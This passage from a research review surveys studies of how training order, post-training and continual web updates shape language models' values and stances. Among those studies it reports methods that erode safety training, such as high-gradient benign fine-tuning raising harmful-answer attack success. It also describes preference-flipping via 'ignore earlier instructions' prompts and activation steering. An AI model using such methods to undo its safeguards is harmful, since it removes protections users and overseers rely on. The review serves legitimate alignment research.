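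The timing experiments only partly match a chronological run. In such a run, text expressing a new norm would appear late, like the late documents in the studies by Tice and Minder. Text expressing an old norm would appear early and then become rare, a pattern that none of the three main timing studies tested. Newer writing would also argue against the old norm, whereas most of the ordinary text in these experiments was unrelated to the inserted values.

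A direct test would train models on the same documents in all three orders and then give them identical post-training, because the differences Minder and colleagues found stayed small until post-training. Testers would then ask the models moral questions with and without a date. Training a model with 3 billion parameters took Minder and colleagues about 6,300 GPU-hours. Three such runs would take about 19,000, slightly less than Tice and colleagues report for a single model.

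## Whether later training overrides earlier norms

When later text changes a model's default answer, the old attitude may still be recoverable, and further training may remove the new answer. For example, a model that has stopped defending caning might start again after a little training on something else, or it might lose its new position without returning to the old one.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) fine-tuned models to behave safely, and later fine-tuning undid much of that behavior. When they trained the models on safety data again, the safe behavior returned faster than it had first developed. The later fine-tuning had changed the models' default behavior, but some of the effect of the earlier safety training remained. Any model can learn safe behavior from safety data, so only a faster return is evidence that the earlier disposition survived.

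### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models have a spring-like property they call elasticity. In their account, a model resists being moved away from its pretrained behavior (resistance) and returns quickly to that behavior when later training disturbs the model (rebound).

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. The lower the model's loss on a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text. They represent each dataset as a tree whose branches are the possible continuations, weighted by frequency. A model of limited size can store only the top levels of the tree, so storing more of one dataset leaves less room for the others. Large datasets take priority because improving the code for a large dataset saves more bits in total than the same improvement for a small one.

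Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller amount of further training data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. The theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where l = |D₃|/|D₂| and k = |D₁|/|D₂|

Both derivatives are positive, and Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a little further training should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

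The theorem requires k to be very large and l very small. It also assumes that the datasets are separate and that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as their main theoretical limitation. A more serious limitation for questions about training order is that the theorem treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, so the result depends on their sizes but not on which came first. Taken literally, the theorem would give the same result for shuffled data. It may explain why a large dataset outweighs a small one, but it can't explain a recency effect.

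To test resistance to further training, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Imitating an earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable the imitated answers are, so the earlier checkpoints' answers may just have been easier to predict.

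The rebound experiments are more convincing. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favorable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Scores fell fastest at first in the models with the most positive training, then leveled off, and the models with more positive training ended up with worse scores than those with less. The one-parameter toy model can explain the faster fall, because a model that starts further away moves faster, but in the toy model it would never drop below the others. The initial fall was also steeper for larger models and for models with more pretraining.

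However, the negative examples also pushed the models in that direction, so the fall doesn't prove that pretraining was pulling them back. Harmless data is a better test. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. When they chose the examples with the largest gradients, attacks designed to get harmful answers from a Qwen model succeeded 18.4% of the time, up from 2.1% before fine-tuning. With examples of typical gradient size, the rate rose only to 5.8%. The high-gradient examples also left both models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts.

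The support is modest. High-gradient examples pushed the final layer's parameters slightly more toward their pretrained values, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.41, and the affected components differed between the two models. Many of these examples were also short-answer tasks, while aligned models tend to give long answers. Some of the movement toward the pretrained model might therefore reflect a change in answer length rather than in what the model values.

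Huang and colleagues explain rebound without reference to the amount of pretraining. In the simplest version of their formula, with a one-token answer to a single prompt, the probability S of a safe answer changes at each step by

ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) (a − b) · (p − π)

Here π holds the model's current token probabilities and p those of the training data, while a holds the model's probabilities among safe answers and b those among unsafe answers. The part containing p is the driving force from the data, and the part containing π is the rebound force. If there is only one possible safe answer and one unsafe one, the rebound force is 1 − 2S, which is −0.8 when the model is safe 90% of the time and +0.8 when it is safe 10% of the time. If each kind of answer is instead spread evenly over ten wordings, the force is a tenth as strong. The paper's experiments with more and less varied training data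 were consistent with this prediction.

On this account, a strong leaning is easy to reverse in either direction, and the model has no special tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. The rebound also happens only if the model is trained on new data. If the training data match what the model already produces, p equals π and the model does not change.

### When an assistant acquires its stances

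Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances during post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic's questions to get the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

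Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value.

Supervised fine-tuning had a large and fast effect. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, mostly because the chatbot had declined to take a side, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to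 follow instructions, so they could change a model's stance on immigration without intending to.

The researchers then applied three kinds of preference training. PPO trains a separate reward model and penalizes the language model for moving far from its starting point. DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model and minimizes

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

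where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, π the current model and π_ref the model at the start of the stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. SimPO drops π_ref and asks only that the preferred answer beat the other by a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on two standard datasets changed stances very little. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, both more than half the 0.38 increase from fine-tuning. They attribute the generally small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style.

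So they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer, and trained models to prefer one side. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the Llama model that had first been trained on WildChat.

| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
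| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO could clearly override a default. Climate action is a better example than abortion of one position displacing another, because support fell by 0.40 as opposition rose. On abortion, the model had mostly been neutral, and nearly all of the new opposition replaced neutral answers. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between the methods to their formulas, but they ran DPO at a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could account for much of the gap. They also didn't test whether the old stances could be recovered.

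### Five training paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did try to reverse the preferences they had trained. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They rewrote the questions in many ways and mixed the two groups' answers in proportions from 0% to 100%. The models then went through one of five training paths:

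- supervised fine-tuning alone
- fine-tuning, then DPO
- fine-tuning, then GRPO
- fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO
- fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers from the model and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The researchers measured a model's leaning by its agreement score, n₁/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gave the first group's majority answer and n₂ is the number on which it gave the second group's.

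On questions that the training data covered, all five paths left the models leaning further toward the majority side than the data did. This exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came last, after DPO, and strong when DPO came last. The sequence of methods therefore matters, but the difference isn't purely an effect of order. Only the final stage used one-sided data, while the earlier stages used a balanced mixture, so swapping the stages also changed which method delivered the one-sided data.

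The researchers tested whether later training could remove a preference, starting from 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to an even split. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. On the paths that included GRPO, no mixture restored balance for some starting points. Old preferences persisted most on the three-stage paths, but those models had trained on the original mixture for two stages instead of one, which may explain part of the difference.

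Liu and colleagues then tried five ways of pushing the finished models toward the opposing group's answers. They told the model that some source endorsed the opposing answer, instructed it to ignore earlier instructions and choose that answer, steered its activations toward that answer, scaled down the parameter changes from the last training stage, or fine-tuned it on opposing answers. The flip rate is the percentage of answers originally matching the model's favored group that switched to the opposing group's. The table shows flip rates for models with two training stages, and its last column shows them for further fine-tuning after three stages.

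| Leaning after first → final stage | Endorsement | Instruction | Steering | Shrinking last update | Further fine-tuning | Further fine-tuning (three stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → neutral | 21 | 58 | 30 | 7 | 27 | 50 |
| Neutral → Democratic | 9 | 39 | 30 | 13 | 29 | 41 |
| Neutral → Republican | 2 | 10 | 16 | 11 | 36 | 44 |
| Republican → Republican | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
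| Democratic → Democratic | 2 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 26 | 28 |
| Republican → neutral | 4 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 28 | 84 |
| Democratic → neutral | 1 | 5 | 3 | 21 | 39 | 26 |
| Republican → Democratic | 1 | 2 | 5 | 59 | 37 | 83 |
| Democratic → Republican | 2 | 6 | 23 | 48 | 35 | 62 |

Once a model had switched preferences, its new preference was hard to change with a prompt. Judged by prompts alone, that preference looks as firm as one held from the start. Scaling down the last training update brought back about half of the old answers, but some recovery is almost guaranteed, because removing the update entirely would restore the earlier model.

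Further fine-tuning is a better test of whether the old preference survived. Models that had switched sides flipped more easily than models that never changed, but the latter had also had more training in favor of their final position. Models that started out neutral are a fairer comparison. After two stages, the switched models flipped about as often as the ones that started neutral (35% to 37% against 29% to 36%). After three stages, the switched models flipped far more often (62% to 83% against 41% to 44%), probably because some trace of the first preference remained and made it easier to restore. These figures come from one model and one set of political questions.

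### Objectives that don't contradict each other

Developers often train a model for one quality and then another without meaning to undo the first. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then a second, testing four pairs of objectives in both orders. They report the share of test pairs on which the trained model favored the better answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no change. The table shows this score for the objective trained first.

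| First objective | Second objective | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF data) | Helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF data) | Harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF data) | Helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF data) | Harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 |
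| Following instructions | Honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| Honesty | Following instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 |

Later training weakened the earlier objective in five cases, left it about the same in one, and improved it in two. How strongly the model learned the first objective seems to affect whether it lasts. Harmlessness persisted in the PKU data, where the model had learned to separate good answers from bad ones by a margin about 15 times as large as in the HH-RLHF data. Honesty and instruction-following reinforced each other, and training on either one improved the other before the model was trained on it directly.

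After the harmlessness stage on the PKU data, the average margin for helpfulness nearly doubled, but the share of pairs with an improvement fell by ten percentage points. A few large gains evidently raised the average despite many small losses.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two objectives and found them nearly perpendicular in every case, with cosines between −0.007 and +0.028. They take this as evidence that direct opposition was not the main cause of the losses. This evidence is weak because directions in a space with millions of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular whatever their relationship, as Bach and colleagues note about their own measurements. But the HH-RLHF data supports the same conclusion. Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with reversed labels in it and very few shared prompts, yet helpfulness still fell by more than ten points.

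### How unrelated training eroded concern for animals

Two studies tested whether a value taught through documents would survive ordinary post-training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an already instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with concern for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions and answers with the same message. They then gave both models ANIMA, a test of 26 questions about situations that affect animals, and a language model judged the answers.

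The model trained on documents scored 77%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the difference may not be due to format. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction data, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%. The first 2,500 examples eroded the value in the document-trained model, but the rest of the gap closed because the question-and-answer model improved.

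This seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where the effects of documents about well-behaved AI mostly lasted through post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that training order may explain the difference, because they trained on their documents after instruction tuning. But in another of their experiments, the documents came straight after pretraining, and instruction tuning still greatly reduced compassion. A simpler possible explanation is that they used less text, about 5 million tokens of documents, while even the smaller amounts in *Alignment Pretraining* were 500 million.

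Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, asked whether the subject of the later data matters. They took a Llama model trained on 3,000 animal-compassion documents and fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness (from Dolly) or computer code. They report the effects as d, the average difference between two models' scores on the same questions divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

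| Model | Score on 30 English ANIMA questions | d (before minus after) |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 60.2% | |
| Helpfulness fine-tuning | 35.7% | 1.12 |
| Coding fine-tuning | 65.2% | −0.19 |

The helpfulness data caused a large drop in the score, while the small gain from the coding data could easily be chance. One question came from a farmer considering a cull of wild horses. The helpfulness model explained permits and costs. The coding model also listed culling, but it mentioned ethical concerns and alternatives such as fertility control. A low score can therefore mean that the model no longer raises animal welfare unprompted, not that it has become indifferent to animals. Seawell and colleagues suggest that the value may be suppressed rather than destroyed, but they didn't try to recover it.

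They explain the difference by saying that helpful conversation probably shares more internal representations with moral advice than code does. This is plausible, and it fits the full formula from Huang and colleagues, in which training examples count more when they resemble the test question. But the quality or format of the helpfulness data could also be responsible. The model trained on it also did worse on control questions, falling from 56% to 22%, which suggests more general damage. Dolly is also the dataset in which Bach and colleagues found that short-answer tasks caused much of the harm. Without a third subject, such as mathematics, the experiment can't show whether helpfulness data is unusually harmful or coding data is unusually safe.

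Reinforcement learning gave less consistent results. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, GRPO lowered the scores to 15.4% with helpfulness prompts and 30.3% with coding prompts, so coding also weakened the value with this method. The earlier animal study found that a similar stage did not reduce compassion, although both studies used an OpenAssistant reward model to score general helpfulness.

### When to expect an override

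Later training is more likely to override an earlier norm when the two directly conflict, but conflict is neither necessary nor sufficient. DPO reversed models' stances when every pair of answers opposed the old position, but PPO barely changed them with the same pairs. Helpfulness and concern for animals both declined during later training that contained no arguments against them. The later data may have weakened these values because it dealt with similar requests, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one comparison whose conditions also differed in several other ways.

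The amount of data needed to override a norm depends on how firmly the model has already learned it, since the most partisan models needed the most opposing examples. The training method also matters, and supervised fine-tuning followed new data most closely in the study of training paths. But comparisons between methods are hard to interpret because learning rates and the amount of earlier training often differed too. Most of these experiments measured only the model's default answer, so the evidence that an old disposition survives comes mainly from faster relearning and from the three-stage models that flipped back easily.

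Slow change in web text differs from post-training in ways that could make an override easier or harder. Elasticity depends on the earlier data being far larger than the later data. In the chronological run by Fabre and colleagues, the seven earlier years together contained only seven times as much text as the last year. If the theory is right, the older text should pull the model back much less strongly than pretraining data does after post-training.

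On the other hand, web text rarely presents a norm as the correct answer to a question. Liu and colleagues trained on paraphrases of their test questions, and the effect was smaller on questions the training hadn't covered. A web snapshot also mixes supporters and opponents of a norm, and the balance may shift by only a few points a year. The model can associate each view with a different kind of writer, whereas post-training examples are all written in the voice of one assistant. Many of the post-training experiments also updated only about 1% of the parameters, for a few hundred steps, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a year's worth of pretraining.

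Post-training would also come after the last snapshot and could quickly reset the model's stances. Two assistants whose base models were trained on text from the same decades in different orders might therefore give the same answer about caning. The order could still affect which attitude returns when developers train them again.

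## Repeated updating on a changing web

A developer who wants a model to know about recent events can retrain it from scratch on all the text gathered so far, or continue training the existing model on newly gathered text, which is called continual pretraining. Developers typically retrain from scratch (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025, *TiC-LM*). Companies seldom disclose whether a new version of an assistant started from the old one's parameters, so it is unclear whether anyone now updates a deployed model continually. If they do, the newest web text could change the model's answers with each update.

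### What happens in an update

In the chronological run by Fabre and colleagues, the learning rate stayed high while training moved from one snapshot to the next. A monthly update starts from a finished model, whose learning rate has already fallen close to zero. The model would learn little at that rate, so the developer raises it, trains on the new snapshot and lowers it again. Each snapshot is therefore the last data the model trains on until the next update.

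The developer can also mix older text into each update, a method known as replay. Suppose the update in month t uses B tokens, and a share α of them comes from the new month. If the earlier months divide the rest equally, each supplies

(1 − α)B / (t − 1)

tokens. With α = 1/t, every month gets the same amount, so in month 114 less than 1% of the update is new text. With α = 1/2, half of it is new and each of the 113 earlier months supplies about 0.4%.

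An assistant also needs post-training. The developer can keep a copy of the model from before post-training, update that copy, and then post-train it again. Training the finished assistant directly on web pages would avoid repeating post-training, but it might weaken the assistant's ability to hold a conversation.

### Eleven years of monthly updates

Li and colleagues built their benchmark of 2.9 trillion tokens from 114 Common Crawl snapshots, dated May 2013 to July 2024. They ran more than 150 experiments on parts of it, with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. In a run of 220 billion tokens, the first snapshot supplied half of the text and the other 113 supplied equal parts of the rest.

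For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch at intervals of roughly two years. They then measured every model against the last of these seven, which had trained on text from all 114 months:

R(i, j) = L(i, j) − L*(j)

Here L(i, j) is the loss on month j of a model updated through month i, and L*(j) is the loss of the comparison model on the same month. A positive number means the updated model predicts that month's text worse than the comparison model does. The table gives averages for models with 3 billion parameters trained on 440 billion tokens in total. Each update raised the learning rate either to the same peak or to a peak that declined from month to month.

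| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same peak, no replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Declining peak, no replay | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Same peak, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Declining peak, half replay | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Same peak, equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

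Without replay, the model showed a recency effect on ordinary web text, predicting the current month best and earlier months much worse. Using replayed text for half of the training data removed nearly all of the forgetting but made predictions for the current month slightly worse. Giving every month an equal share left too little room for new text. Li and colleagues also tried two methods that penalize an update for changing the model too much. One had no effect, and the other reduced forgetting less than replay did.

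The best peak learning rate for the updates was 0.0001, thirty times lower than in the initial training. Higher peaks made every measure worse. Earlier work had advised returning to roughly the original rate. Li and colleagues suspect their result differs because their updates were smaller and more frequent.

The model updated with half replay and a declining peak learning rate about matched the retrained models on earlier months and beat them on current and later ones, using 2.6 times less compute. But the comparison favored updating, because a retrained model could be nearly two years old when tested, and the last one had trained on only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model. With equal numbers of tokens, a model retrained on the same months did better than the updated one.

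One control run, which comes close to a test of order, took the model trained on the first snapshot and trained it on the other 113 months all at once. It scored 49.9 on a set of 22 general tests, between the scores of the best monthly runs at 220 and 440 billion tokens. The order of the later months seems to have made little difference to general ability.

### Where replay hurts

Replay helped on subjects that change slowly and hurt on subjects that change fast. The table shows the same measure for the current month on four specialized kinds of text.

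| Test text | No replay | Half replay |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 |
| Documentation for NumPy, an older programming library | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| Answers on Stack Overflow, a programming site | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Documentation for PyTorch, first released in 2016 | −0.002 | 0.032 |

PyTorch did not exist in 2013, so replaying a snapshot from that year uses tokens without teaching the model anything about it. But mathematics from 2013 is as useful for training as mathematics from 2024, and the older snapshots contained more of it.

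Replay mattered less for retaining general facts. On Wikipedia text, models trained without it still performed well, even on passages that had not changed. They often performed best on a given month after training on crawls from years later. This fits Fabre and colleagues' evidence that later pages renew older knowledge.

A norm that people are abandoning probably behaves more like PyTorch than like mathematics. Suppose 90% of old passages about caning are favorable, but only 10% of new ones are. If half of an update is replayed old text, 50% of the passages about caning in it will be favorable, the same as in shuffled data. Replay therefore preserves old attitudes along with old knowledge. This is an inference, because *TiC-LM* measured loss and general ability in models without post-training and didn't test values.

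### One update to six finished models

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an update closer to what an outside developer might attempt in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They trained six open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages that Common Crawl had collected after each model's cutoff. The main set had 6 billion tokens, and a broader set had 40 billion. They used no replay. They then asked the models questions drawn from daily news about events before and after the cutoff.

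Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff, and the average gain across all six was 0.043 in F1. Five also improved on questions about earlier events, by an average of 0.027. Average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model, though one of the OLMo models lost 0.06 on a test of common sense.

Many individual answers changed in ways the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, the larger OLMo model went from wrong to right on 26.0% of questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across 191 combinations of model, settings and data, the two rates rose together, with about 0.6 correct answers lost for each additional one gained. Öncel and colleagues conclude that learning and forgetting are one process, in which changes that store new facts disturb old ones.

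Guessing could produce much of the same pattern. If a model guesses on 40% of true-or-false questions and guesses again after an update, about 10% of all its answers will change from wrong to right and another 10% from right to wrong, without any learning or forgetting. Lucky guesses are less likely on multiple-choice questions, and on those about earlier events, the larger OLMo model lost only 5.7% of its answers. Some forgetting probably did occur, but how much is uncertain.

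The milder forgetting doesn't contradict *TiC-LM*. It followed a single update, whereas Li and colleagues applied 113. The new snapshots also contained a lot of old material, which Öncel and colleagues regard as a kind of built-in replay. The tests differed too, since news questions measure facts, while loss on web pages also depends on things like formatting, which a model can forget without losing any facts.

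Models trained on more text relative to their size generally learned less from the update, as elasticity would predict, but Llama 3.1 8B didn't fit the pattern. The model families also differ in many other ways.

### Separate models for separate periods

Forgetting isn't a problem if new text never changes the old parameters. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six separate models, or experts, of 480 million parameters each. Each expert saw web text from one two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about year t_q, the system ignores experts trained on later text and combines the probabilities of the rest:

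P(next token) = Σ w_k P_k(next token), over experts k no later than t_q

The weights w_k add up to 1. They can be equal, or a small additional network can set them according to the input. To update the system, a developer trains a new expert without changing the old ones.

On 10,063 questions whose answers change over time, the versions with learned weights scored about 3 percentage points higher than ordinary models with 3 billion parameters. The ordinary models had to use a year stated in the prompt, while the system of experts could exclude later answers automatically. The system did worse on general tests, where its best version averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single 480-million-parameter model trained on all 100 billion tokens. Each expert was trained on only 9 to 25 billion tokens. The six experts together have about 2.9 billion parameters, so the system takes considerably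 more computation to run than the single model that outscored it.

Faro and colleagues didn't test values. Weighting the experts equally would blend the periods. For example, if the experts' probabilities of approving of caning were 90%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, from oldest to newest, the system's would be 50%. Using only the newest expert would give 10%, but would also discard most of the training text. The design at least makes the choice of period explicit. However, as in other work, the periods are based on crawl dates, so the expert for 2023–2024 was also trained on many older pages.

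### What is changing in the text

AI-written text is spreading quickly on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, used two programs to detect AI text, and corrected for the programs' estimated errors. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

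*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower estimate, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used a detector called Open Pangram, but only Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors. Differences in language don't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. The true share is therefore very uncertain, but both studies show rapid growth.

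AI-written text is less common on the sites that other important sites link to. In August 2026, it appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group of sites and 27.5% in the least central group, which includes the sites of dog walkers, roofing contractors and pizza restaurants. Much of the new text is therefore probably advertising or practical information that contains little about morality, and a filter for educational quality would remove much of it.

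Meanwhile, some publishers are withdrawing their text. A website can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. In late 2025, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Blocking was more common among popular sites and news outlets. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that below 60% of the 500 largest news publishers blocked AI crawlers, compared with below 10% of large retailers. More recently, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, reported that 41.3% of the sites IPTC monitors block Common Crawl, though that sample presumably leans toward news.

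Outlets that block AI crawlers also differ from those that don't in factual reliability and political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Among neutral outlets, 58.0% blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. These differences could change a model's political defaults even if writers' views stayed the same.

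Actual training data shows some sign of a shift. In FineWeb, a widely used training set drawn from Common Crawl, the share of text from "hyperpartisan" sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, presumably counting only sites with a political rating. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused this. The label covers more than propaganda, because it applies to any site whose links came mostly from registered supporters of one party. Typical word pairs on left-leaning sites included "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH" (the American medical research agency), so universities and their news pages evidently count. The educational quality of FineWeb rose slightly over the years.

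The amount of text about AI systems has probably also grown since ChatGPT appeared. This matters because such text can change how an assistant behaves, but no published study seems to have measured its growth in a way comparable to these studies of AI-written pages.

### Would the updates change an assistant's values?

An assistant's default answers should shift with the web if the norms expressed in web text change, the latest text has extra influence on the model, and post-training does not cancel the difference. Under these conditions, the answers should shift even if the developer only wanted to add recent news.

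Opinion on some moral questions almost certainly changes over time, and the mix of views in a web snapshot can also shift with who writes and which sites allow crawling. But a snapshot changes more slowly than new writing does, because old pages persist. In a July 2026 sample, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but on only 10% of all pages. If nearly all the AI-written pages date from after the release, then pages published since then make up at most about 30% of the sample.

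Suppose that half of the old pages on school discipline approve of caning, but only 20% of the new ones do. If 35% of a snapshot's pages are new, approval in the whole snapshot is

0.65 × 50% + 0.35 × 20% = 39.5%

Approval among new writers has fallen by 30 points, but approval in the snapshot has fallen by only about 10. If half of the update is replayed text with 50% approval, approval across the whole update is about 45%. Old pages therefore weaken the argument that one update would cause a sudden shift. They count less against gradual drift, because each year's new pages join the next year's stock while some of the oldest pages disappear.

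AI-written pages could slow the change. If people use an assistant trained in 2023 to write articles in 2026, those articles may carry the assistant's older attitudes into the newest snapshot. Visokay and colleagues warn that earlier models increasingly shape the norms of later ones through the web, but they measured only how common AI text is, not the attitudes it expresses.

There is good evidence that text seen late in training has more influence on a model's factual knowledge and loss. But frequent updates may have less influence than the end of a long chronological run, because developers use lower learning rates for them. With the same weight decay, a learning rate thirty times lower makes older updates last thirty times as many steps. Replaying older data also weakens the recency effect. For values, timing experiments by Tice, Minder and their colleagues showed that late documents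 can change a model's choices, but many of those documents were about the behavior the researchers tested. An ordinary web snapshot, by contrast, contains a few scattered pages about caning, most of which give conflicting views.

Post-training is the most doubtful part of the argument. Öncel and colleagues gave updated and original models the same post-training, and knowledge from the update survived supervised fine-tuning in both model families they tested. Preference training then strengthened it slightly in OLMo and weakened it slightly in Llama. But the post-training data would not be expected to contradict these facts. Bhatia and colleagues found that a model's stance on immigration could shift to match its fine-tuning data within the first tenth of fine-tuning. If a developer repeats the same post-training after every update, the model's answers will probably stay fairly stable on topics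 the post-training covers well and are more likely to drift on questions it leaves out.

Developers may also update the post-training data, for example with recent conversations or new human ratings. The model's values could then change even if the web stayed the same, and a test of the finished assistant wouldn't show whether the web data or the post-training data caused the change.

### Should a model's values follow the web?

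In *ProgressGym*, Qiu and colleagues argue that keeping an assistant's values fixed could do lasting harm. Training data reflects the moral mistakes of its time, including ones nobody yet recognizes. Assistants repeat these mistaken views to very many people, which may strengthen the views and slow the kind of moral change that ended slavery. Qiu and colleagues call this value lock-in. A model with fixed values would then hold society back as well as lag behind it.

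They think updating on current opinion isn't enough to prevent this, because an assistant that repeats today's consensus still reinforces it. They therefore want models that can anticipate moral progress. They compared following each century's preferences with extending past trends into the future, and scored the results by closeness to the values of later centuries. Following scored slightly higher with DPO (31.7, against 31.3 for the best extrapolation), but extrapolation scored higher with reinforcement learning from human feedback (29.5 against 23.3). They call these results exploratory, and the models that stood in for past societies only weakly reflected their periods.

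Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about which direction moral progress takes, yet their test of progress gives more credit for matching later values. By that measure, a society that reintroduced caning in schools would have made progress because the change came later. A model can't distinguish moral improvement from a change in fashion by dates alone, so it needs some other standard.

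The lock-in argument also depends on assistants having a strong influence on people's values. The lead author of *ProgressGym* examined this with a different team in a sequel. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modeled N − 1 users and one AI system that are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes private observations and also consults the system, which learns from all the users. The users don't realize that its answer already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

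(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the system trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the system. With 100 users, it is enough for both to exceed 0.1. Above this threshold, confidence grows exponentially from repeated opinions, while new observations add to it at only a steady rate. Errors made early on therefore become permanent.

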